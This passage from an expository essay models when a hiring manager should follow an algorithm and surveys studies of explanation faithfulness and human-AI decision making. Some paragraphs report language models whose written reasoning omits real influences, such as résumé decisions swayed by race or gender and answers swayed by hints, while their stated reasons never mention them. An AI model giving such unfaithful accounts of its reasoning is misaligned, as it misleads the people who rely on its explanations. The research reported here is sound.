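| Experience only | 56% | 40% |

If both places contain a positive feature, the decisive place does too, so the applicant is certainly suitable. If the algorithm found only a certificate, the applicant is unsuitable only if the certificate is noise, which would mean both parties were wrong about which place is decisive.

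A manager with greater comprehension skill responds more to an attention difference and less to a comprehension difference. She is better at knowing where to look, so anything she overlooked there matters more, and she has less reason to accept that she should have looked elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why the lung radiologists described earlier used their algorithm more than the breast radiologists did, since finding a nodule depends mostly on attention.

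### The threshold for a comprehension difference

Suppose for the moment that the manager and the algorithm can't both have overlooked a certificate. In a comprehension difference, there are then two possibilities. Either the work history is decisive and the applicant is suitable, or the certificates are decisive, the applicant is unsuitable and the experience is noise. The odds of the first against the second are

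p_A(1 − p_D)γ(1 − λ) to p_D(1 − p_A)(1 − γ)λ

If γ and λ were equal, they would cancel out, and the manager should follow the algorithm whenever its comprehension skill was at least as high as hers. But in the example γ is slightly higher than λ, so a positive feature is a little more likely to come from the decisive place than from the other. This gives the algorithm a small advantage, because it is the one pointing to a positive feature.

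The full formula also allows for a certificate that both of them missed. The manager should follow the algorithm if p_D is no higher than

p_I = p_A(a + b) / [(1 − p_A)g + p_A·a + (2p_A − 1)b]

where a = (1 − λ)/λ, g = (1 − γ)/γ and b = (1 − π_D)(1 − π_A). The values in the table make a about 3.348, g about 3.049 and b about 0.015. The threshold is then 2.606 divided by 3.289, or about 0.79.

So a manager who is right 75% of the time about what is decisive should follow the algorithm, and one who is right 85% of the time should not. The threshold is close to the algorithm's comprehension skill, p_A = 0.775, and rises with it. If p_A were 0.90, the threshold would be about 0.91. As a rough guide, a manager should follow the algorithm in a comprehension difference if it is better than she is at judging what is decisive, or nearly as good.

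The threshold would be higher if she needed less than an even chance to say yes. In a firm that interviewed anyone with at least a one in three chance of being suitable, even the manager with a skill of 0.85 should follow the algorithm, because she puts the candidate's chance at 40%.

If the manager says yes and the algorithm recommends no, the assumption about imagined evidence supports her. She has seen a certificate, so it exists, and the algorithm's failure to find it gives her no reason to doubt that. The algorithm should change her mind only if it treats the work history as decisive, neither of them has seen any relevant experience there, and her comprehension skill is below a lower threshold, about 0.76 with the same values.

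### Checking the reasons in a hiring case

Suppose the manager has rejected the applicant for lack of a certificate, and the algorithm displays two reasons for an interview: a site-safety certificate on page 3 and eight years of relevant experience.

She should first ask herself whether she missed the certificate, because she considers it decisive. She may have seen it and dismissed it because it covers a different kind of site. If so, the algorithm hasn't used any evidence she overlooked, and the disagreement is about how much weight the certificate deserves.

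If she did miss it, she should check that it is on page 3. The model makes this step unnecessary by assuming that nobody imagines evidence, but real algorithms do report things that don't exist. Li and colleagues prove that their main results still hold if false sightings are rare enough. With the example's values, their proof allows the algorithm to report a nonexistent feature in no more than about eight of every million empty places. The results may well hold at higher rates, but the probabilities change quickly. If the manager has a comprehension skill of 0.85 and saw nothing in either place, and the algorithm reports only a certificate, the probability that the applicant is suitable is 96% without false sightings. It falls to 81% if the algorithm reports a nonexistent feature in 1% of empty places. At 5%, it falls to just under one half, so she should keep her original answer. Finding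 the certificate on page 3 brings it back to 96%.

A claim that something is missing needs the same check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open language models factual questions with a short profile of each possible answer. The models had to choose an answer and explain what was missing from one they rejected. When a model named a specific fact as missing, the rejected answer's profile contained that fact about 32% of the time.

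Reasons are most useful when the manager can check them quickly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that a person and an algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone if the algorithm's explanations help the person verify its recommendation. For example, the manager can look up a page number, but not a reason like "strong overall fit".

She should also avoid mistaking a familiar reason for a verified one. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment agency used an algorithm to help assess people's risk of long-term unemployment. At three job centres, the counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's assessment. Their confidence in the final assessment rose when those features matched what they already believed caused unemployment.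 Wan and colleagues consider this extra confidence unwarranted, since the match is weak evidence that the assessment is right.

If there is no certificate on page 3, or if the manager had already seen it and discounted it, she is left with the eight years of experience, which she should also check. She should compare her comprehension skill with the algorithm's only after that. She probably doesn't know either figure, so the best guide would be a record of earlier applicants whom she and the algorithm assessed from the same facts but weighed differently. Overall accuracy also depends on attention, so an algorithm could have an excellent overall record just because it never skips a page.

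### When the displayed reasons are not the real ones

A certificate on page 3 counts in the applicant's favour whether or not the algorithm relied on it. The manager would have said yes if she had seen it, so once she has checked it she doesn't need to trust the algorithm. In a comprehension difference, she has to trust the algorithm's judgement that work history is decisive. She can reasonably do so only if that judgement produced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output, and they have found many unfaithful ones.

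Feature-attribution methods, a common way of producing explanations, score each input for its contribution to a prediction. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, on models that predict house prices and wine quality. If the scores are faithful, changing the top-scoring input should move the prediction more than changing the lowest-scoring one by the same amount. It didn't in 6% of cases for house prices and 20–26% for wine. Changing inputs scored as nearly irrelevant affected the prediction or the explanation in 26% to 33% of cases. Spieker and colleagues note that the method isn't always at fault, because an input can matter only in combination with others. But a manager who takes a low score to mean that the algorithm ignored an input will often be mistaken.

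Wan and colleagues describe a related problem with SHAP, which divides credit among inputs that carry similar information. If an algorithm uses age along with several inputs that depend on it, such as graduation year and length of career, age can rank lower among the reasons even if it is the root cause of the recommendation.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, can also mislead. A heatmap centred on a tumour does not establish that the model relied on the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a collection of brain scans in which a model can predict the type of tumour from information outside it. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests heatmaps from medical models that process both images and text. It checks whether the heatmap overlaps the abnormality more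 than it overlaps randomly placed boxes, whether it matches outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output. Each of these models failed at least one test. Simpler classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three, so heatmaps don't always mislead, but a hospital would need to test its own system.

Language models produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but no more certain to reflect how the model reached its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race and gender. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The researchers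 examined 63 résumés for which changing those signs changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A manager can't correct for this by assuming that the bias always runs the same way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same in both versions. All five models estimated salaries about 1% to 3% higher, on average, for the male versions. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But when the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

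The visible explanation can also leave out something that appears in the model's longer working. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, its working contained words related to the hint but its visible answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither the working nor the answer contained them. The share of cases in which only the answer left them out ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

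These figures may overstate the problem. Young counted every answer that matched the hint, even though a model would sometimes have made the same mistake without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own answers help predict how they will answer similar questions. An explanation can leave out an important influence and still be informative about others.

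Even complete reasoning may not show which part was decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning by rerunning the model many times from before and after that step. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work in two steps that looked almost the same, but one made no difference to its final answer and the other raised the probability of that answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning were poor at picking out the important steps, especially when the final answer was correct. Responses to harder problems were more likely to contain at least one step that mattered. Karvonen and Marks similarly suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Screening a résumé is easy by comparison, and a model can produce a plausible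 justification afterwards.

A more reliable way to test a stated reason is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method on a model that kept misstating the range of a random-number function. The model made the mistake because of the names of the function's inputs. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when they were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effects of such changes better than reading the conversation alone.

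The manager's firm could do the same by deleting the eight years of experience from the application and running the algorithm again several times. It should also delete something irrelevant of similar length for comparison, because any edit can change the recommendation. Rastogi found that adding an irrelevant sentence to the profile a model had just criticised changed its choice more often than adding the same sentence to a profile it hadn't mentioned. If the algorithm still recommends an interview without the experience, the manager has little reason to believe work history was decisive. She can still use the recommendation and the algorithm's past record, but she has to work out the source of the disagreement as if the algorithm had given no reasons.

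## Inferring the source when the reasons are hidden

Suppose the hiring manager has rejected an applicant and the algorithm recommends an interview without saying why. It may have found a certificate she overlooked, or it may weigh work history more heavily than she does. She can't check either possibility on the screen, but she can estimate how probable each one is and decide on that basis.

### A weighted average of two sources

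Let "yes" mean that the applicant is suitable. Given everything the manager knows, including the fact that the algorithm disagrees with her,

P(yes) = P(attention difference) × P(yes if attention difference) + P(comprehension difference) × P(yes if comprehension difference)

Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find the two weights, which add up to 1. Each weight multiplies a probability she would hold if the algorithm showed its reasons. She should change her answer to yes if the sum of the two products is at least one half.

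A manager has a comprehension skill of 0.82, and the other values are the same as in the previous section. She treats certificates as decisive and saw none. She saw relevant experience in the work history but treats it as noise. On her own, she gives the applicant a 24% chance of being suitable, so her answer is no. The algorithm then returns yes. In 1,000 disagreements of exactly this kind, she should expect the following:

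| What is in the application | What the algorithm found | Is the applicant suitable? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, and a certificate she missed | The certificate, and perhaps the experience | Yes | 145 |
| Experience, and a certificate they both missed | The experience | Yes | 4 |
| Experience only, and work history is decisive | The experience | Yes | 386 |
| Experience only, and certificates are decisive | The experience | No | 465 |

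The 145 cases in the top row are attention differences. All those applicants are suitable, since both places contain a positive feature. The other 855 are comprehension differences, and 390 of those applicants are suitable, a share of 0.456. If the algorithm showed her that it had found only the experience, she would therefore keep her original answer. With the reasons hidden, her probability is

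0.145 × 1 + 0.855 × 0.456 = 0.535

and she should follow the algorithm.

Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect and say that the more persuasive source of disagreement "subsidizes" the less persuasive one. A one-in-seven chance that she missed a certificate is enough to make her accept a recommendation she would usually reject if she could see the reason for it.

The effect changes this manager's decision only because her threshold of 0.5 lies between 0.456 and 0.535. With or without the reasons, she would refuse an interview if she required a probability of 0.6 and offer one if she required only 0.4.

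### The threshold when reasons are hidden

A general rule comes from comparing the ways in which the applicant could be suitable with the one way in which the applicant could be unsuitable. As before, a = (1 − λ)/λ and g = (1 − γ)/γ, which are about 3.348 and 3.049. After we drop the factors that all the possibilities share, their relative weights are:

- **1 − π_D** if there is a certificate that she missed. The applicant is suitable. Comprehension skill doesn't enter, because the algorithm can find a positive feature whichever place it treats as decisive.
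- **(1 − p_D)p_A·a** if there is no certificate and work history is decisive. The applicant is suitable, and the manager has misjudged what matters.
- **p_D(1 − p_A)g** if there is no certificate and certificates are decisive. The applicant is unsuitable, and the algorithm has misjudged what matters.

For the manager in the example, the weights are 0.181, 0.467 and 0.562. The two that favour the applicant add up to 0.648, which is more than 0.562, so she should follow the algorithm. Solving for the comprehension skill at which the two sides are equal gives the threshold for hidden reasons:

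p_U = (p_A·a + 1 − π_D) / (p_A·a + (1 − p_A)g)

With the example's values, this threshold is 2.776 divided by 3.280, or about 0.85. The threshold for a known comprehension difference was about 0.79. A manager whose skill lies between the two will reject the algorithm's recommendation if she knows that they differ only over what is decisive, but will follow it if she doesn't know why they differ.

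The thresholds differ mainly because of the term 1 − π_D, the chance that she would miss a certificate if there were one. If the algorithm shows that it relied on the experience and also found no certificate, that term shrinks from 0.181 to about 0.005. She and the algorithm would both have had to miss the certificate and also differ over which place is decisive, so the term becomes (1 − π_D)(1 − π_A), about 0.015, times the probability that they differ, about 0.32. In the table, about 15% of all applications contain a certificate, compared with only about 0.5% of those in which the algorithm found none.

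The algorithm's attention skill cancels out of p_U. A less attentive algorithm outputs yes less often, but in this model the rate falls by the same proportion under all the possibilities above, so a yes provides the same evidence regardless of attention skill. The algorithm's comprehension skill, however, strongly affects p_U.

If the manager saw nothing in either place, she should follow a hidden yes whatever her comprehension skill, because the applicant is then 80% likely to be suitable. With a skill of 0.82, she would put 70% on an attention difference, which would make the applicant 95% likely to be suitable, and 30% on a comprehension difference, which would again make it 46%. A manager with a different skill would divide that 80% differently between the two explanations but reach the same total. Her opinion about which place is decisive can't help her, because she has seen nothing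 that distinguishes the two and doesn't know which one the algorithm relied on. The skill threshold of 0.85 therefore applies only to a manager who has already seen the experience and dismissed it.

### Why less attentive people should be easier to persuade

A manager who often overlooks things should assign a higher probability to having overlooked something this time. Li and colleagues call this the attribution effect. The next table keeps the comprehension skill at 0.82 and changes only her attention skill. In each case, she again saw the experience but no certificate.

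| Attention skill | Probability of an attention difference | Probability of yes, reasons hidden | Threshold, known comprehension difference | Threshold, reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.819 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

As her attention skill falls, the threshold for a known comprehension difference hardly changes, because the algorithm has also searched for a certificate and its attention skill is high. The threshold for hidden reasons rises steadily and reaches 1 once her attention skill is below about 0.31. She should then follow every yes with hidden reasons, even if she always knows what is decisive.

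Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the hidden threshold is higher than the visible one unless the person notices everything, in which case the two are equal. The gap widens as attention skill falls. So if two managers have equally good overall records, the one who skims but understands the job has more reason to defer to an unexplained recommendation than the one who reads every line but sometimes misjudges what matters.

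### More persuasion is not more accuracy

Hiding the reasons makes the manager in the example follow the algorithm more often and be wrong more often. In the 1,000 disagreements, she follows every recommendation and is right 535 times. If she could see the reasons, she would follow the 145 recommendations based on a missed certificate and refuse the other 855, most of which are wrong, and she would be right 610 times.

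Someone who wants only to be right can't expect to gain from seeing less. If the algorithm shows its reasons, she can ignore them and decide as she would have without them, so the best use she can make of them is at least as good as having none. L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved more generally that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates by Bayes' rule on facts she has learned for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends Good's proof to uncertain evidence, which would cover a manager who is only fairly sure that a displayed certificate is genuine.

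Over all applicants, including those on whom the manager and the algorithm agree, this manager would be right about 90.2% of the time alone, 92.5% with the algorithm's recommendations but not its reasons, and 93.2% with both. The algorithm alone would be right 90.4% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the recommendation itself, so a firm that can't obtain trustworthy reasons still has good grounds for using it.

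Economists have a standard example of persuasion that doesn't improve accuracy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor can choose the kind of investigation in advance but must report its result truthfully. He picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge, who knows all this, considers an incriminated defendant 50% likely to be guilty and convicts all 60. She is right about 70 of the 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody. The averaging effect has the same structure, since strong and weak cases share one label and their average strength is just enough to persuade.

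The proof that free information can't hurt holds only under certain conditions. *The Value of Knowledge* points out that finding something out must not change the facts that matter, and gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. For the manager, reasons are no longer free if reading them takes time she would have spent on the application. She must also be sure that she will use them properly. If she expects a vivid but irrelevant reason to sway her, she may sensibly decide not to look. The result also applies only to a person who cares solely about the right answer, so hiding reasons could still improve the decisions of someone who also wants to look competent, as a later section explains.

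### When the two answers agree

Reasons can change a decision even when the manager and the algorithm agree. Suppose the manager with a skill of 0.82 sees nothing in either place and says no, and the algorithm also says no. If she learns only the algorithm's answer, the probability that the applicant is suitable falls from about 6% to under 2%, and she moves on to the next application.

Now suppose the algorithm shows its reasons for saying no. It found a certificate, but it treats work history as decisive and found no relevant experience there. The manager would have said yes if she had seen the certificate, because she considers it decisive. With her skills, the probability that the applicant is suitable rises to 59%, so she should offer an interview even though she and the algorithm had both decided against it. A manager with a comprehension skill below about 0.76 should still say no,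 because the algorithm is then more likely to be right about what is decisive. If the manager had noticed relevant experience that the algorithm missed, the certificate and the work history would both count in the applicant's favour, and she could be certain that the applicant was suitable.

With the example's values, seeing the algorithm's reasons would lead her to overturn a no they had agreed on for only about 101 applicants in 10,000, of whom 61 would be suitable. These reversals still account for almost a third of the accuracy she gains from seeing the reasons. A firm that reviewed only cases where its managers and algorithm disagreed would miss this benefit.

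When her answer and the algorithm's are both yes, the algorithm's reasons never give her cause to change hers. Either the algorithm relied on the certificate she saw, or it also found something in the other place.

### When hiding the reasons makes an algorithm less persuasive

In every disagreement so far, the person's answer is no and the algorithm's is yes. If the answers are reversed, averaging can work against the algorithm. In an attention difference, the algorithm also treats certificates as decisive but has missed the one the person saw, so a comprehension difference is now the more persuasive source.

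A manager with a comprehension skill of 0.73 sees a certificate and no relevant experience and judges the applicant suitable, but the algorithm disagrees. If the algorithm shows that it treats work history as decisive and also found no experience, the probability that the applicant is suitable is 0.47, and she should change her answer. If its reasons are hidden, she must allow for a 13% chance that it overlooked the certificate, in which case the applicant is 92% likely to be suitable. This raises the overall probability to 0.53, so she should keep her answer. Hiding the reasons lowers the skill level below which she should defer to the algorithm from about 0.76 to about 0.71.

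When the manager's skill is below 0.71, hiding the reasons again makes the algorithm more persuasive. A manager with a skill of 0.70 should accept a no given without reasons even when the algorithm had only missed the certificate, a mistake she would have noticed and ignored if she had seen the reasons. Li and colleagues also find that the attribution effect reverses in these disagreements, making more attentive people easier to persuade. The effect is small with the example's values, where the threshold with hidden reasons is about 0.70 for an attention skill of 0.6 and 0.71 for a perfect one.

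False alarms produce a similar reversal. Suppose the manager perceives every feature correctly, while the algorithm detects every feature that is present but also reports 10% of absent features as present. She has seen experience but no certificate, and her comprehension skill is 0.77. If she can see that the algorithm relied on the experience, her probability of yes is 0.53 and she follows it. If she can't see its reasons, it may have relied on a nonexistent certificate, so her probability drops to 0.46 and she doesn't follow it. Hiding the reasons lowers the threshold on her comprehension skill from 0.79 to 0.74.

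Real people and algorithms make both kinds of error, so the direction of the effect depends on how common each kind is. In the original example, the probability was 0.535 when the reasons were hidden. It would fall to just under one half if the algorithm also made false sightings in 5% of empty places. The averaging effect should therefore be strongest where algorithms are good at finding things that people overlook and seldom report things that aren't there. A person has much less reason to think that she missed something when the system raises many false alarms, as in breast screening, where most flags are false.

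The remaining exception is a manager with very good judgement. If her comprehension skill is above the hidden threshold of 0.85, and she has seen the experience and dismissed it, she will refuse an unexplained yes. At a skill of 0.90, she puts a 17% chance on a missed certificate, but her overall probability is only 0.42. If the algorithm had found a certificate and shown it to her, she would have changed her mind at once. An unexplained yes still persuades her when she saw nothing in either place, so the overall result depends on how often each situation arises.

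| Comprehension skill | Changes from no to yes per 10,000 applicants, reasons visible | The same, reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 304 | 842 |
| 0.90 | 318 | 326 |
| 1.00 | 337 | 326 |

These figures count only applicants on whom the two disagreed. The order reverses above a comprehension skill of about 0.94, where an algorithm that shows its reasons is slightly more persuasive overall, because people who are nearly always right about what matters respond to evidence but give little weight to another opinion.

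### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation requires the manager to know four skills, two of her own and two of the algorithm's. Her own attention may be the hardest to judge, since people are unaware of what they miss. If her attention skill is 0.6 but she believes it is 0.95, and her comprehension skill is 0.82, she will calculate a probability of 0.48 and refuse to follow the algorithm, when she should have calculated 0.61 and followed it. The attribution effect helps inattentive people most, but only if they know they are inattentive.

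A modest error about the algorithm's comprehension skill matters just as much. If she thinks it is 0.70 when it is 0.775, her probability in the main example falls from 0.535 to 0.45. The visible and hidden thresholds in that example are only about five percentage points apart, and few firms could measure a colleague's judgement that precisely, let alone separate it from attention. When the reasons are hidden, the firm's records may eventually show who was right in each disagreement, but not whether the algorithm had found something or had weighed the same things differently. So the firm would have to estimate judgement and attention from cases in which it could see the reasons, or from a separate audit.

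She might more honestly say that her comprehension skill is between 0.78 and 0.86. Her probability of yes with hidden reasons is then between 0.48 and 0.58, so the rule of one half gives no answer. *Can free evidence be bad?* also shows that Good's theorem about free information doesn't carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

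The model's assumption of independent errors can also fail. A certificate in a badly scanned attachment, for example, may be hard for everyone to find. In the extreme case, the algorithm misses every certificate that she misses. Every disagreement is then a comprehension difference rather than an attention difference, so hiding the reasons has no effect. In the main example, her probability would be 0.48 with or without the reasons, and she would refuse.

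Shared misjudgement about what is decisive widens the gap between her probabilities with visible and hidden reasons, whereas shared blind spots close it. Suppose the firm trained the algorithm on its managers' past decisions, so that it tends to be wrong about what matters when they are. Let the probability that both are wrong be 0.10, where independence would make it about 0.04. When they disagree about what is decisive, the algorithm, which has the lower comprehension skill, is now more likely to be at fault, for the reason given earlier about shared errors. In a known comprehension difference, her probability that the error is her own drops from 0.46 to 0.42. But such disagreements have also become rarer, so a yes with hidden reasons is more likely to come from a missed certificate. The chance of an attention difference rises from 0.15 to 0.21, and her probability with hidden reasons stays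 at 0.54.

The restriction to two places matters less than it might seem. If we add a third place that could be decisive, keep all the skills the same and divide the mistaken choices equally between the wrong places, a manager who has seen only the experience gives a known comprehension difference a probability of 0.43 and a hidden yes 0.55. The division into two sources is more artificial. Li and colleagues considered defining an attention difference as any difference in what the two parties noticed, and a comprehension difference as any difference in what the two parties treated as decisive. They decided against it because both could then occur at once, which would complicate the analysis. A real manager usually gives some weight to everything she reads. She may have missed a minor qualification that would have changed her mind only if she had also valued the work history a little more,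 and there is no single correct way to divide that disagreement between attention and comprehension.

The comparison also assumes that the visible reasons are the real ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) addresses the fact that methods for explaining a model after it has made a prediction can disagree. When they do, at least some of the explanations must be incomplete or wrong. Suppose the display sometimes mentions only experience when the algorithm also found a certificate. A manager who sees "relevant experience" then can't rule out a certificate, and that possibility can persuade her much as it can when there is no display. In the main example, if the display omits more than about 51% of the certificates the algorithm finds, her probability of yes rises above one half and she should follow the recommendation.

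Finally, she has to know that the algorithm gives no reasons in any case. If its developers let it display a missed certificate whenever it finds one and give no reason otherwise, she could infer from the lack of a reason that the disagreement is about comprehension. Her probability would return to 0.456, and the averaging effect would disappear.

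## How people's inferences depart from Bayes' rule

The hiring manager in the previous section gave every possible source of a disagreement its correct probability. To find out how close real people come to this, researchers need to know what a person believed before and after seeing the algorithm's answer, and what that person should have believed afterwards. The last is the hardest to work out because it depends on how accurate the person and the algorithm are and how much of their evidence they share.

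### Too little weight on the algorithm

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an algorithm's predictions and sometimes without. The algorithm gave a probability for each abnormality but no reasons. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

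The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's own readings in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the algorithm's by 18%, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

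log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the algorithm's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the algorithm's prediction and her own reading, provided that the likelihood ratio includes only the information the prediction adds to her reading. The radiologists gave the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. The weights act as exponents on ordinary odds, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

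Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the algorithm then makes a prediction that is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If her evidence and the algorithm's are independent, she should now put the chance at 71%. With the average radiologist's weights, she would put it at 35%.

This changes the averaging effect. In the main hiring example, the manager's probability should rise from 24% to 53.5% when she sees an unexplained yes, just enough to change her decision. If she used the radiologists' weights, it would rise to only about 34%, and she would still refuse the interview.

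The radiologists didn't appear to think badly of the algorithm. Before starting, they read about its performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

### Counting shared evidence twice

The algorithm and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already used much of the evidence behind the algorithm's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared models in which radiologists allow for this overlap with one in which they treat the prediction as independent of their own reading. The model that assumed independence fitted their behaviour far better.

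This mistake can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and the algorithm gives one patient a probability of 25%. For someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, that triples the odds. But suppose the radiologist has seen something suspicious on it and puts the chance at 60%. If the algorithm usually gives such suspicious scans a much higher probability than 25%, its low figure should make her less sure. If she treats it as independent evidence, with the average weights, she will instead go up to about 66%. In the experiment, when the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, though under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

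The researchers sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap, and measured how the algorithm's prediction changed her actual error. The error is the gap between the probability she gave and the specialists' answer (coded as 0 or 1), and it averaged about 0.22.

| Update if she ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
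| Right direction, but larger than it should be | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The predictions made so little difference on average because the gains in the top row nearly cancel out the losses in the other two.

Underweighting the algorithm can also hide the failure to allow for overlap. Suppose the radiologist starts at 20%, and the prediction multiplies the odds by 10 on its own but only by 2 once we allow for what she has already seen. She should end at 33%, and with the average weights she ends at 35%, because her two mistakes almost cancel. If a training course persuaded her to give the algorithm full weight but didn't teach her about the overlap, she would end at 71%. Telling doctors only to trust an algorithm more could therefore make them less accurate.

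The estimate of 0.26 assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap. In the model that fully accounts for the overlap, the weight is 0.53, though that model fits worse. Radiologists underweighted the algorithm under both estimates, but by quite different amounts. The specialists who set the standard are also human readers, so if they tend to miss the same things as the radiologists, the experiment will have undervalued the algorithm's evidence. But the results held up when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways.

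### Explaining disagreements away

Some of the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had a reason for discounting the algorithm, such as an older scan it hadn't seen or a suspicion that it judged bone age from the wrist. The older scan was real evidence, but the suspicion was weaker because the doctors couldn't check what the algorithm had used, and a method that relies on the wrist might still be accurate.

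A reason for dismissing the algorithm is useful evidence only if it comes to mind more often when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right. The doctor from earlier is wrong in 85 of every 130 disagreements. Suppose she can think of a reason to dismiss the algorithm in 80% of the cases where it is wrong, but also in 60% of the cases where it is right. Finding a reason then lowers the probability that she is wrong only from 0.65 to 0.59. If she treats the reason as decisive, she will side with herself in most disagreements and usually be mistaken when she does. The risk is greater for an inventive doctor, who can nearly always think of a reason.

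Li and colleagues use attention to explain why the lung radiologists relied on their algorithm more. These radiologists may instead have relied on it because they could check it, without thinking any harder about what they might have missed. A lung radiologist can look again at a marked spot and see whether there is a nodule, while a breast radiologist who looks again at a patch of tissue may be no closer to knowing whether it is malignant. The two explanations are difficult to separate in three departments of one hospital, because overlooked evidence is usually also easier to check than a difference of judgement.

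Radiologists using the same tool also vary a great deal in how often they reject its findings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an algorithm that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the algorithm's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all.

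We can't tell from a rejection rate who was right. A radiologist with excellent judgement should reject more of the algorithm's findings than one with poor judgement, and the radiologists may have had different kinds of patients. But if these differences in judgement and patients are modest, rejection rates from almost none to half vary too widely for every radiologist to have been giving the algorithm the correct weight.

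### Overestimating one's own accuracy

An early study by Green and Chen (2019) suggests that people may not know how much weight to give an algorithm's judgment or their own. According to *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), online participants who predicted loan defaults and court appearances with an algorithm's help couldn't effectively judge its accuracy or their own.

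Caplin and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an algorithm's estimate of that probability. Participants weren't told the right answers during the experiment. Without the algorithm's help, they classified 65.5% of the faces correctly, but their average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and almost four in five were overconfident.

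The two-answer rule shows how such overconfidence affects a disagreement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used the same photographs and an algorithm that classified 76.3% of them correctly. If errors are independent, someone who is 65.5% accurate is wrong in about 63% of her disagreements with that algorithm. If she believes she is 76.1% accurate, she will think she is wrong in only about 50% of them and see no reason to prefer the algorithm's answer, even if she knows exactly how accurate it is.

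In the experiment, the algorithm's help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, but 68% of those who had it did worse than they would have by always copying its answers. People with a better idea of their own accuracy gained more. Caplin and colleagues measured each person's calibration by the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

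People who were overconfident in their own judgment did worse when the algorithm was right, because they overruled it, while underconfident people did worse when it was wrong, because they gave up correct answers.

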